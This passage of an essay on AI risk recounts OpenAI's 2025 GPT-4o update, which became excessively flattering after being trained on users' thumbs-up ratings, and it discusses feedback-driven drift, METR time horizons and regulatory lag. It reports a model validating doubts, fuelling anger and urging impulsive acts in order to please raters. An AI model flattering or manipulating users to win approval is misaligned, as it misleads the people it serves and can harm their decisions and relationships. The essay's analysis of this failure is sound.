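On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company later said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies, which weakened another part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

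Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister to a chatbot. A reply that takes the user's side gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time, and one that suggests apologising gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time. Training on these ratings will favour taking the user's side. If the user and their sister are still not speaking a year later, nobody will go back and give the reply a thumbs-down. This is a small example of Christiano's worry that AI will pursue what people can measure at the expense of what they want.

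OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in an update and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is good evidence that immediate feedback can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about lasting harm, because the update was available for only a few days.

The company also acted quickly because the flattery was obvious. If it had made the model slightly more flattering in each of ten updates, users might have got used to it, as people get used to warmer weather. A developer could guard against this by comparing new models with much older ones and by following some users for months.

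OpenAI promised more protection against gradual harm only after the sudden, embarrassing failure that led to the withdrawal. It said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly and trial users liked the model.

### Is AI still a slow risk?

METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

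One expert in the Delphi study predicted in 2025 that by 2030 models would complete engineering tasks that take a person 40–80 hours. At METR's rate, the time horizon would pass 40 hours in January 2027 and 80 hours in May. The expert meant that models would do such tasks reliably, which is harder than the 50% success rate used for the time horizon, but the prediction still looks much too cautious.

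AI risks that depend mainly on what models can do may therefore be much closer than the phrase "long-term risk" suggests. If an AI-assisted attack becomes possible in three years, even an official who discounts harm at 7% a year should give it 82% of the weight of the same attack today. The delay is then a poor reason to rank the risk low, although the official may still doubt that the attack will happen.

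Faster AI progress doesn't make every harm appear sooner. Suppose children who rely on AI tutors become worse at solving problems for themselves. Researchers may need ten years to find out how this affects the children's working lives, however quickly the tutors improve. By then, children will be using very different tutors, and the results may no longer apply.

Even a quick study can fall behind AI progress. The experts finished the Delphi survey in November 2025, and the researchers published it in June 2026. At METR's rate, the time horizon would almost quadruple in seven months. Laws usually take longer. PPC Land reports that European legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2027. At METR's rate, the time horizon would grow tenfold in a one-year delay.

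The earlier formula for committed harm depends on how fast exposure grows, so we shouldn't put METR's 3.6 months into it. A model that can do tasks ten times as long doesn't necessarily harm ten times as many people. To estimate exposure, regulators could require companies to publish how many people talk to a chatbot for several hours a day. While waiting for evidence on whether such heavy use is harmful, regulators would then know how many people were at risk.
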